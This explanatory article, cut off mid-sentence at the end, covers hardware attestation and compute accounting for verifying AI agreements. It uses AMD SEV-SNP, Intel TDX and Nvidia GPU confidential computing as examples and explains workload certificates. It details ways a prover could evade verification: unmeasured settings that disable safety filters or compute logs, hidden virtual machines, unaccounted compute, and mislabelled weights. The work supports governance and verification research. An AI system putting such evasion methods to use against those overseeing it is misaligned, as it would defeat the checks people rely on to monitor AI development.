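# Hardware attestation for verifying AI compute, and the cost of evading it at chip level

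## What would attestation of AI chips be used to verify?

Hardware attestation lets a processor sign a statement about its own identity and the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check the statement without having to trust the machine's owner. Many video games already depend on it to keep out cheaters, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. A small security component in the player's computer, the trusted platform module, signs a record of what the computer loaded when it started up. The game company's server can then reject a machine whose record shows tampering, without relying on the word of a player who may be cheating.

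Researchers have proposed using the same technique on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A government could then check how a company or another government was using its chips.

Attestation relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. A hash can therefore identify a program or an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. When a chip records the hash of the software it is loading, engineers call that hash a measurement. A digital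 signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone alters the message, the check fails. In attestation, the secret key is stored inside the chip, where the owner should be unable to read it, and the chip's vendor vouches for the public key.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) goes further. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the other software on the machine and from the machine's owner. Vendors sell the feature as "Confidential Computing". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, reports that Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built versions of it or announced plans to. In a pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit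 OpenMined used some of these versions to run safety evaluations confidentially.

Every check of this kind relies on something that is not itself checked. The verifying server accepts the report because it is signed with a key, and it accepts the key because the vendor promises that it put the key into a genuine chip and gave no copy to anyone else. The root of trust is the component or key at the end of this chain, which everyone assumes to be trustworthy. That assumption carries little risk for a game company, but it may be the whole difficulty in verification between hostile governments.

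### Why the rules are about computing

A rule on AI development has to apply to something physical. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and anyone can copy them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for targeting computing power instead. Training the most advanced models takes huge amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The clusters are large enough to find, and inspectors can count chips and operations. A government can also withhold chips from a particular buyer, which it can hardly do with an idea. Supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues reject counting electricity instead because it has so many other uses.

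This reasoning weakens as algorithms and chips improve. Each year a developer needs less hardware to reach a given capability, so a fixed limit becomes less effective. CNAS makes this criticism of export controls, which have to keep expanding to have the same effect. Baker and colleagues accept that no rule is likely to contain a particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the frontier, so that others have time to prepare defences before a new capability spreads. They also consider only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Smaller jobs may escape verification, which seems tolerable for rules about training frontier models but less so for rules about using them, since a dangerous model might do harm on fairly few chips.

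*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three goals that cover much of what such rules might require.

The simplest rule to state is a limit on the computation used to train a single model. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (round figures, for illustration). Reaching the limit would then take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is about nine and a half months on 10,000 chips. To verify that nobody has broken the rule, an inspector can subtract the chip-hours of jobs already confirmed as harmless from the total available and show that too few remain for a forbidden run. The inspector doesn't need to understand every job. The count has to cover more than one building, however. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps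 5,000 chips each could share a single training run over a network, and that a developer who wanted to hide a run would probably do this.

Another rule might require a company to serve the public the same model that outside testers examined. Otherwise, the company could submit a well-behaved version for testing and deploy a different one. An inspector could check by comparing hashes of the two sets of weights, but would need to trust the hash reported by the deployed machines. Attestation is meant to provide that trust. The value of a match would still depend on the quality of the tests, and Scher and Thiergart considered the science of testing AI models to be at an early stage.

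Attestation could be used to verify that export-controlled chips have stayed in a permitted country. In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under licence from the US government. The Commerce Department had just tightened its rules again, and the new curbs also covered overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of December 2024, according to CNAS, officials had no reliable way of telling who held a chip once it had left the country. In one reported case a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A trustworthy report of each chip's location would have exposed that scheme, but it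 would not expose a rental, where the chips stay put and the forbidden user logs in from abroad.

### Prover and verifier

The literature on AI agreements borrows two terms from computer science. The prover is the party that has to demonstrate something, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The prover may be a company or a state. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state under a treaty often has both roles at once, because it tries to show its own compliance while examining everyone else's.

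How much a verifier can assume varies considerably. A company that rents AI chips from a cloud provider may want proof that its program is running unaltered and that the provider's staff cannot read its data. This is the usual commercial purpose of a TEE. The customer generally trusts the chip vendor, and the provider has a strong incentive to keep its customers, so the main threat is a dishonest employee or an intruder.

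A domestic regulator faces a prover with more to hide, perhaps a company that has run a bigger training job than it declared. But the regulator has the legal power to send inspectors, demand records and prosecute. It can also question the chip vendor if the vendor falls under the same law.

A rival state has very little of this. The prover may now be a government with capable intelligence services and years to work on the chips in private. The vendor is no longer neutral either. A Chinese verifier looking at American data centres would be relying on signatures from chips that an American company designed, and an American verifier would have the same problem with Huawei's. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend judging every mechanism against the most advanced state attackers. CNAS notes that commercial mechanisms of this sort are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker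 with physical access to the hardware, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would keep data secret against all state-level capabilities.

A prover is least willing to give access to a rival state, which could steal its model weights and training code or learn about any military or intelligence work done on its AI chips. Attestation between governments is appealing largely because a signed hash lets a verifier confirm that two files are identical while learning almost nothing about their contents.

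### The four tasks

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's work into four tasks. The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it has used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then has to:

1. confirm that the prover did the declared work as claimed, for instance that this code and this data really produced this model;
2. confirm that the work has the properties the rule demands, such as a passed safety evaluation or training data free of prohibited biological sequences;
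3. find any undeclared use of data centres that the verifier already knows about;
4. find any data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that the prover has kept hidden.

The list is meant to cover every way a company could have trained a forbidden model: lying about the job, declaring it honestly and hoping nobody would notice it was forbidden, running it on known chips without declaring it, or running it on hidden chips. If the verifier can rule out all four, no large violation remains.

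The whole scheme is therefore about as good as its worst part, because a prover who means to cheat will choose the task at which the verifier is weakest. Suppose the verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres. A careful cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the real chance of detection would be about 30%, and extra work on declarations would not raise it. A cheat might also spread small violations over several tasks so that none looks large by itself. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task lower than the overall one.

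Attestation helps most directly with detecting false declarations, because a chip can sign a record of what it ran. A TEE can also run the verifier's tests on the prover's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Undeclared work on known chips is harder to rule out, because the verifier needs evidence of what the chips did not do during unexplained hours. Chips in a hidden data centre send the verifier no reports, so somebody has to find them first, by tracking chips from the factory or through informants and intelligence.

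For this reason Baker and colleagues supplement the chips' own security features with five other approaches: devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each of the six could eventually cover all four tasks, but that a determined prover could probably get round the technical ones, including on-chip features, until substantial further research has been done.

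### The question in late 2026

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on the US Congress to pause advanced AI development, while President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Two months earlier, the US and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks about the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to lead to comprehensive governance. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would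 monitor compliance.

Any agreement between these two countries to pause or limit training would have the same gap, and attestation is one of the few proposals for filling it that would not require either side to open its models to the other. Whether it could do so depends largely on the claim that hardly anyone could afford to defeat it, because the signing key is inside the silicon and a prover would have to make custom chips. If so, a verifier would have to worry about only a handful of states and companies. But there may be a cheaper way to defeat attestation than making a chip, or more actors may be able to make one than the claim assumes.

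## How does a chip prove what software it is running?

The steps are much the same across vendors, though the details differ. AMD's server processors are a good example. Their SEV-SNP security feature lets them run confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, and a confidential one runs inside a TEE. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the process from the factory to the final check.

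### The key and its certificates

AMD burns secret values into fuses in each processor during manufacture, where no software should be able to read them. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip. It derives the attestation key from the fused secret and the firmware's version numbers, using a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse.

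The key therefore belongs to one chip running one set of firmware versions. When AMD fixes a security hole, the updated chip gets a new key, and a verifier can refuse signatures from the old one. Someone who stole only the old key couldn't work out the new one. All of this fails if an attacker extracts the secret fused into the chip, as researchers have already done with some first-generation SEV-SNP chips.

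A verifier can use a signature only if it knows whose key made it, so AMD issues certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. AMD keeps a root key in specially protected hardware and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

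The verifier checks this chain from the report back to the root. No higher certificate signs the root, so the verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the root's public key in advance. If it downloaded the root with the other certificates, an attacker on the network could replace the whole chain with a false one. The verifier also has to check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

AMD offers a different signing key for some cloud companies that don't want customers to identify individual chips. Reports signed with this key still show that the processor is a genuine AMD product, but not which one it is. A verifier checking chips against a declared list would have to require reports signed with the ordinary key.

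### Recording what the machine loads

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a small program called the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Applications load last. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the hardware can either control this sequence or record it.

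Secure boot controls which software a chip runs. Each boot stage checks the signature on the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. This keeps out intruders, but it does little against a prover who holds the signing key and can sign any software. Measured boot records a hash of each component without blocking any of them, and the verifier then decides whether the software was acceptable.

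The chip keeps the record in a register, a small storage slot that software cannot simply overwrite with a value of its choice. Software can only extend it, by this rule:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Each stage extends the register with the next stage's hash before handing over control. When a malicious bootloader starts running, its hash is already recorded and it cannot remove that record.

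With firmware F, bootloader B and kernel K, and a register that starts at zero, the three updates are:

R₁ = hash(0, hash(F))

R₂ = hash(R₁, hash(B))

R₃ = hash(R₂, hash(K))

AMD uses a hash function called SHA-384, whose output is usually written as 96 characters. To keep the numbers small, suppose instead that the "hash" in the update rule multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's own hash, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The three components have hashes of 23, 58 and 41. In the last column, somebody has changed one file in the bootloader, so its hash is 90 instead of 58.

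| Stage | Register with the original files | Register with the altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware (23) | 23 | 23 |
| Bootloader (58, or 90 if altered) | 17 | 49 |
| Kernel (41) | 59 | 81 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value is different because it depends on everything that came before. It also depends on the order, so the register would end at 14 if the bootloader came before the firmware.

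This toy function would be useless in practice because an attacker who had altered the bootloader could hide the change by loading a kernel with a hash of 19, which would bring the register back to 59. An attacker has no such shortcut with SHA-384.

AMD applies the same idea in finer detail. When the owner of the hardware launches a confidential virtual machine, the Secure Processor measures its initial memory one small block, or page, at a time. For each page, it hashes together the measurement so far, the hash of the page's contents, the address where the page will sit, its type and its access permissions. Moving unchanged code to a different address therefore changes the result. In a typical launch, the final measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's settings (its "command line") and the processor's starting state.

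### Requesting and checking the report

The verifier first sends a fresh random number. Software inside the virtual machine passes the number to the Secure Processor, which creates a report of about a kilobyte and signs it with the attestation key. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the chip's identifier and some security settings. It also has 64 bytes that the software can fill with any data, and the random number goes there. If the prover reused a report from a day when the machine was running approved software, the number would be wrong.

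A fresh report could still come from a different computer than the one the verifier is connected to. To rule this out, the software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair for encrypting the connection and puts a hash of the public key in the same 64 bytes. The verifier can then tell that its encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine that the report describes.

The verifier then checks the certificates, the signature and the contents, in that order. A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, and a genuine chip will also sign a report about forbidden software. So the verifier compares the contents with reference values it worked out beforehand. The measurement must match exactly, the firmware must be recent enough, and debugging mode, which would expose the virtual machine to the host, must be off.

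By then the software is already running. An optional AMD feature checks it earlier. The virtual machine's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor stops the launch if the actual measurement differs. Later reports include a hash of the signer's key. A regulator could therefore approve software by signing its expected measurement, and would then only need to check reports for the hash of its own key instead of keeping a list of every permitted version.

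### Keeping the owner out of the memory

A measurement at launch would prove little if the owner could rewrite the program a second later. On an ordinary cloud server, the owner can do this easily because they control the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines and can read and change all their memory.

SEV-SNP prevents this partly by encryption. Data stays readable inside the processor, but the memory controller encrypts everything it sends to the separate memory chips. Each virtual machine has its own key, which the hypervisor never holds.

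The owner can still move encrypted data around. The hypervisor could, for instance, put back an old copy of a page or make an address point to a different page. AMD's chips therefore keep a table that records which virtual machine each page of physical memory belongs to, and the address at which that machine should find it. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the hardware clears the flag showing that the virtual machine had accepted it. The next attempt to use the page causes an error, and properly written software inside the virtual machine will shut down.

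Intel's equivalent, TDX, also encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, and it assigns the sensitive management tasks to a software module that Intel signs (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023, *Intel TDX Demystified*). Customers have to trust Intel to design, make and sign these parts, and to run the service that supplies the certificates.

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single process, or running program, and leaves the operating system outside the protected area. A verifier therefore has less software to inspect, but developers had to write programs specially for SGX and fit them into a small amount of memory. A confidential virtual machine contains a whole operating system and can run ordinary software.

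In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers TDX more relevant to AI governance than SGX because it could in principle isolate an entire virtual machine used for training. But the verifier then has to understand an operating system as well as an AI program. Developers can strip out most of what they don't need, such as remote log-in tools and Bluetooth drivers. Gloria Z points out that they would ideally remove the kernel too, but a GPU needs a driver and the driver needs a kernel.

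### Adding the GPU

The attestation described so far covers only the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor. Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory that the CPU's encryption does not cover, so a GPU needs its own identity. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. A component on the GPU measures its firmware, and the GPU signs a separate report under Nvidia's certificates.

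*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security firm Pattern Labs, describes several ways to connect the CPU and GPU. In the simplest, only the GPU needs a TEE. The CPU passes along encrypted data that it cannot read, and the GPU decrypts it. In another, both processors have TEEs, and software in the CPU's TEE decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it. A third extends the CPU's TEE to include an accelerator that has no confidential computing features.

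Nvidia's system uses one TEE on the CPU and another on the GPU. The two processors set up an encrypted link, and software in the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's report and sends it with the CPU's. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service then checks both reports against reference values. The owner of an AI model releases the key that decrypts its weights only after this check.

The verifier needs both reports. The GPU's report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, but the AI program that gives it work runs on the CPU, and only the CPU's report covers that program. The verifier therefore has to rely on two vendors, and a key stolen from either could undermine the result. A rival state would probably not want Nvidia to run the checking service, so it would have to check the reports itself.

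### How many GPUs, and at what cost?

In August 2025, Nvidia listed a mode in which one confidential virtual machine could use eight GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 (Nvidia, 2025). Ansari's claim in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several of them was therefore already out of date. It relied on an earlier proposal for secure AI hardware.

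In that mode, Nvidia extended attestation to the switches that connect the eight GPUs as well as to the GPUs themselves, but left the NVLink connections between them unencrypted. This weakness may be acceptable in a guarded commercial data centre, but it is harder to accept when the party suspected of cheating owns the building.

The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits built into NVLink. The 2025 release notes still listed the B200, a Blackwell GPU, only for single-GPU use. A user later reported a working eight-GPU system on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now includes the B200 for multi-GPU use. By July 2026 Nvidia was advertising encrypted NVLink across up to eight B200s or B300s.

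Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack, which the company describes as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would start offering Rubin systems in the second half of the year.

Even so, a training run on 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 such racks. A verifier would have to collect reports from all of them and confirm that traffic between racks was also protected. Ansari concludes more broadly that TEEs suit small, bounded checks better than the attestation of a full frontier training run. The case for that conclusion is therefore weaker than it was, but the conclusion is not obviously wrong.

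Confidential computing seems to reduce speed only slightly. Nvidia ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 hardware with confidential computing on and off, using 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Turning it on reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average of about 3.9%. Encryption adds a delay each time the CPU sends work to the GPU, so many small pieces of work slow it down more than a few large ones. Encryption also limits how fast data can move between the CPU and GPU.

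These are the vendor's own figures, and they cover only inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Training involves much more traffic between GPUs, so the slowdown could be different. But if the inference figures are roughly right, speed is not a serious reason for a company to refuse attestation.

### What the measurement leaves out

If every signature is valid and every value matches, then according to Asad and colleagues, the verifier has learned that a genuine chip with known firmware launched a virtual machine from a particular set of bytes, and that software inside it supplied particular data for the report. The verifier has not learned that the software is safe or honest, since a program with a hidden back door can be hashed like any other. The report also would not reveal a second virtual machine doing something else on the same hardware.

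The measurement is also taken only at launch, so it does not cover files the machine later reads from disk, code it downloads, or changes while it runs. An attacker who broke into the kernel an hour after launch could replace the AI program without affecting the measurement. Asking for a second report with a new random number would not reveal the change, since that report would contain the same launch measurement.

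This matters for AI models because their weights are usually among the files that arrive later. To show which model a machine is running, the measured software has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the report. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme could give two different models the same hash. For example, a company that wants to hide its model's structure might hash the weights as one long list of numbers, but the same list divided into layers differently would make another model. Companies also often round a model's weights to save memory, and a hash taken before the rounding does not identify the model that actually runs.

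### WhatsApp and the settings problem

WhatsApp, Apple, Google and the AI hosting company Tinfoil have all published designs for private AI services, which are meant to prevent the operator from reading what users send. Apple is expanding its service onto Google's cloud using Nvidia's confidential computing. In these services, the user's app acts as the verifier. It requests an attestation report, checks it, and only then opens an encrypted connection to the protected machine. In principle, an outside auditor could make the same check without seeing anyone's messages.

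The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design. According to Gloria Z, the auditors heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement must include any setting that affects how the service behaves, such as switches that turn features on or off, a program's startup options, and environment variables (named values a program reads from its surroundings).

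For example, an AI server might have a setting called "save requests". The auditors read the source code and confirm that the server stores nothing when the setting is off. If the server reads this setting from an unmeasured file, the operator can turn it on later. The program's hash would still match the one the auditors approved, but the server would now keep a copy of every message. Environment variables can be worse, because on Linux one of them can make a program load extra code before its own. The operator would not have to break any cryptography or touch the chip.

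The same trick would work against a regulator. A company could attest to an approved AI server and then use an unmeasured setting to switch off the server's safety filter or its log of how much computing it has done.

Tinfoil's design deals with this by extending the chain. The chip measures the kernel's command line, which contains a commitment to the configuration file, so changing the configuration changes the measurement. The chip also measures a small program that runs first. This program enforces the configuration, collects reports from attached devices such as GPUs, and adds the results to the report that the hardware signs. The method covers only the settings that the designers thought to include, so an auditor has to search for important ones that they forgot.

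### From the hash back to the source code

A verifier cannot learn much from a hash without connecting it to source code that somebody has inspected. The obvious way to do this is to build the program from that code and compare the hashes. They often differ even when nobody has cheated. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, may arrange its output slightly differently each time, include the date, or pick up a newer version of a library. Asad and colleagues note that any of these changes the hash.

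A reproducible build removes such differences. The developers fix the version of every tool and library, and identify each by its hash, so that anyone building from the same source gets the same program, byte for byte. The verifier can then calculate the expected measurement independently.

This is not yet normal practice. Gloria Z describes a common alternative, in which a trusted outside service such as GitHub Actions builds the program and signs a statement of where it came from. That may satisfy a WhatsApp user, but a Chinese verifier would have to trust another American company, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft. The problem also affects the software that runs beneath the AI software, such as Intel's TDX module. Intel has published the module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers must still trust that the version Intel signed is equivalent to the one they reviewed.

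Reproducible builds are also awkward for AI companies because someone has to see the source code, and the code that trains or runs a frontier model can be a valuable secret. Publishing the code would let a verifier check it, but would also reveal it to the company's competitors. A verifier might instead inspect the code at a secure site and keep only the resulting hashes, but would then need to trust the computers and tools at that site.

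A confidential safety evaluation is an easier case, and Baker and colleagues report a pilot of one by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined. In such an evaluation, the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret and the evaluator its test questions, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Each side encrypts its material, and the two agree on a program to run the tests. Each releases its decryption key only after an attestation report shows that this program is running in a TEE. The program then outputs only the agreed results.

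The developer and the evaluator can both inspect the test program before they commit to it, and the program need not reveal how the model was trained. Both have good reason to cooperate, since the developer wants a credible result and the evaluator wants access.

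## Can attestation account for all the computing in a data centre?

An attestation report covers only one confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the owner's hypervisor could start a second one on the same server, with a different model or without the required monitoring. The TEE's isolation also prevents the approved machine from detecting the second one. The owner could also run the approved machine only when the verifier asks for a report, and run something else the rest of the time.

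The verifier therefore also needs to know that the prover's declarations are complete, meaning that they omit at most a small, known amount of computing. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled design, and thinks it looks difficult even for a data centre the verifier already knows about.

### How much could 1% hide?

Her post, which the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, gives an example. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second. All of them appear to be fully occupied with permitted work, but 1% of the computing goes to something else. MIRI's proposed treaty has a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. The whole data centre does 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the hidden 1% does 10¹⁷, and it reaches the threshold in

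10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. Training commonly runs at only about half a chip's peak speed, so the hidden run would take nearly eight months if 10¹⁵ is the peak. A data centre ten times the size would finish it in a tenth of the time.

The lower the limit, the more complete the declarations must be. In a year, these 10,000 GPUs could do about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a limit of 10²⁴ is 0.3% of that. To rule out a forbidden run lasting up to a year, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the facility's computing, or more if the prover could combine spare capacity from several sites. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the hidden 1% would need almost 32 years to reach it, so an error of that size would hardly matter.

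The hidden work in Gloria Z's example needs the equivalent of only 100 chips, far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind. They warn that checks based on random samples and approximations may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise, so enforcing a treaty limit of 10²⁴ would require more than they claim their scheme can do.

### Recording every job

Baker and colleagues propose recording jobs at a lower level than the virtual machine. Every job on a chip depends on the chip's system software, meaning its firmware and operating system. Secure boot normally lets the chip's vendor decide which system software may run. If that authority passed to the verifier, the verifier could insist on software that records every job and signs the record with a key inside the chip. The signed record is called a workload certificate. Developers have already released a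 limited version as open-source software, but the full scheme is only an outline. It has four steps:

1. When the prover loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' requests. It doesn't have to declare the code separately, because it has to load the code anyway.
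2. The system software checks the declaration against the code, the data moving through the chips, or both. During training, for example, the chips regularly pool their results to update the weights. Numbers labelled as weights should therefore take part in that exchange and come out at the end.
3. The system software signs the certificate. For training, this confirms that a particular model came from particular code and data. For inference, it confirms that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input.
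4. The verifier tests the model, data or code for whatever the rule demands. The tests run confidentially, either in a TEE or on a separate cluster that both sides have secured.

The check in the second step could also happen later. The system software would sign a log of the job's data, and the verifier would examine the log with the same confidentiality. The verifier could then keep some of its tests secret, which would make it harder for the prover to design a job that passes them.

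Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 chips for 30 days. The certificate contains hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights. When the company deploys the model, the servers' attestation reports should contain the same hash of the weights. The verifier can then connect the deployed model to its training run and its safety tests without seeing any of the files.

### Is a certificate missing?

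A prover without the chip's signing key cannot forge a certificate, but it could delete one that reveals something it wants to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to detect such deletions, and a verifier could combine them.

The simplest way to detect missing certificates is a secure counter. The chip counts its certificates in storage whose value can only increase, for instance by burning microscopic fuses. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with the count, signed. If the count is 412 and the prover has handed over 409 certificates, three are missing. The count should include certificates that the chip is still preparing. Otherwise, the prover could save a job's results and cut the power before the chip signed anything, leaving the job uncounted. This method assumes that the prover cannot reset the counter and that the counter has enough room for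 every job the chip will ever run.

A chip could instead keep its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier then needs evidence that the power stayed on. It could send the chip an encrypted password at start-up and ask for it back later, since a chip that had restarted would no longer have it. This assumes that the prover cannot copy the password out and restore it after a restart, and that chips can run without interruption until the verifier collects the certificates. A crash would erase an honest operator's records too, so the verifier would need another way to tell an accident from cheating.

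Periodic licences discourage the prover from withholding certificates. Each chip regularly sends its certificates to the verifier and works at reduced capacity unless it receives a confirmation in time, so a prover that blocks these messages loses computing power. Ansari describes a version in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features on Intel processors.

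Licensing works only if the prover cannot remove the restriction from the chip and agrees to accept it. Getting that agreement may be harder, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a known set of the prover's own chips would issue the licences while the verifier monitored all communication with them. The verifier would learn which chips were running but could not turn any of them off. The prover could keep spare licensing chips in a secure place in case somebody sabotaged the first set.

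None of this works if the prover can start the chip with different software, which would neither advance the counter nor send certificates. Many chips let their owner turn secure boot off. Vendors have tried to remove such options with firmware updates, but Baker and colleagues note that some attempts had exploitable flaws. A future chip could include a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle without approved firmware. The verifier could also query chips at random times and require an answer before the prover could restore the approved software. But that needs a live connection, which the prover may refuse if it keeps the data centre disconnected from outside networks for security.

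### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting could expose a job even if the chip ran it with other software. Each certificate records how much computing the job used, perhaps in chip-hours, and the verifier compares the total with the facility's capacity. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover 7.128 million, 72,000 chip-hours are unexplained, which is the 1% in Gloria Z's example.

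For this to work, the verifier has to know how many chips there are, including any outside the official register. The prover also has to claim that its chips were busy almost all the time. If it says that 3% of them were idle or broken, it can easily hide secret work on 1% within that 3%. The prover must also not have secretly sped up its chips, since a faster chip does more work in each recorded hour.

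A verifier that doesn't trust the recorded hours could estimate them from the declared work. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the job needs. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers, so an estimate that relies on it can be badly wrong.

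Suppose a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The run takes about 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 6.9 million at 40%. If the verifier assumes 40% and the company secretly manages 50%, the company gains about 1.4 million unmonitored chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, that is enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well over MIRI's limit. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest company manages only 40%, the extra 1.4 million chip-hours it needs look like a violation.

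Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency, based on the best results for similar jobs, and help honest provers reach it. They still expect significant errors. A company could also inflate its declaration by overstating how many times it ran a job, or by submitting code full of operations it never carried out. Recomputing a sample of jobs might expose some of this, and power meters or network taps could provide independent evidence. Gloria Z adds surprise memory tests, in which a GPU must quickly do a calculation with the weights it is supposed to be holding. A GPU that had loaded something else could not finish in time.

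Counting operations inside the chip would avoid the guesswork about utilisation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because they were built for debugging and are accessible to firmware. Gloria Z notes that researchers have also used such counters to extract secrets from a TEE. One proposed purpose-built meter would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari found no working prototype of any such meter, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop one and that it would need four more years to spread widely enough.

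### Why chips have to check one another

A large training job runs on many chips, and a certificate from one chip covers only that chip's part. Suppose a prover connects 1,000 chips that follow the scheme to 100 that don't. The 100 could exchange data without logging it. A CPU that doesn't follow the scheme could also send unrecorded instructions to an AI chip. The 1,000 chips would still sign certificates, but these would describe only fragments of the job.

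Baker and colleagues therefore want each chip to check its neighbours before working with them. Each chip would have to present a separate certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that it runs the required software. Alternatively, the CPU in charge of the cluster could list every participating chip in the workload certificate, so that the verifier could spot additions and omissions. This alternative works only if the CPU is trustworthy.

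The prover might also swap a chip after the check. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the connections between chips to help verify a cluster's configuration. A replacement chip without the right key could not join the cluster. The same technique could go beyond verification and enforce a limit on how many chips work together. Baker and colleagues also mention tamper-evident cameras and repeated challenges during the job.

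### Which numbers are the weights?

The certificates still depend on the prover's labels. A chip's memory contains only numbers, and nothing about a number marks it as part of a model. A prover could label a small, harmless model as "the weights" and keep the real ones among the "training data". It could also disguise a finished model as ordinary output, or generate forbidden training data inside the cluster, where no input file would reveal it. Code presented as a training program could simply copy in weights computed earlier and hidden in the data, and a genuine chip would then certify a false history.

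Baker and colleagues' partial answer is to make the prover submit training code in a standard structure. Training normally repeats two calculations:

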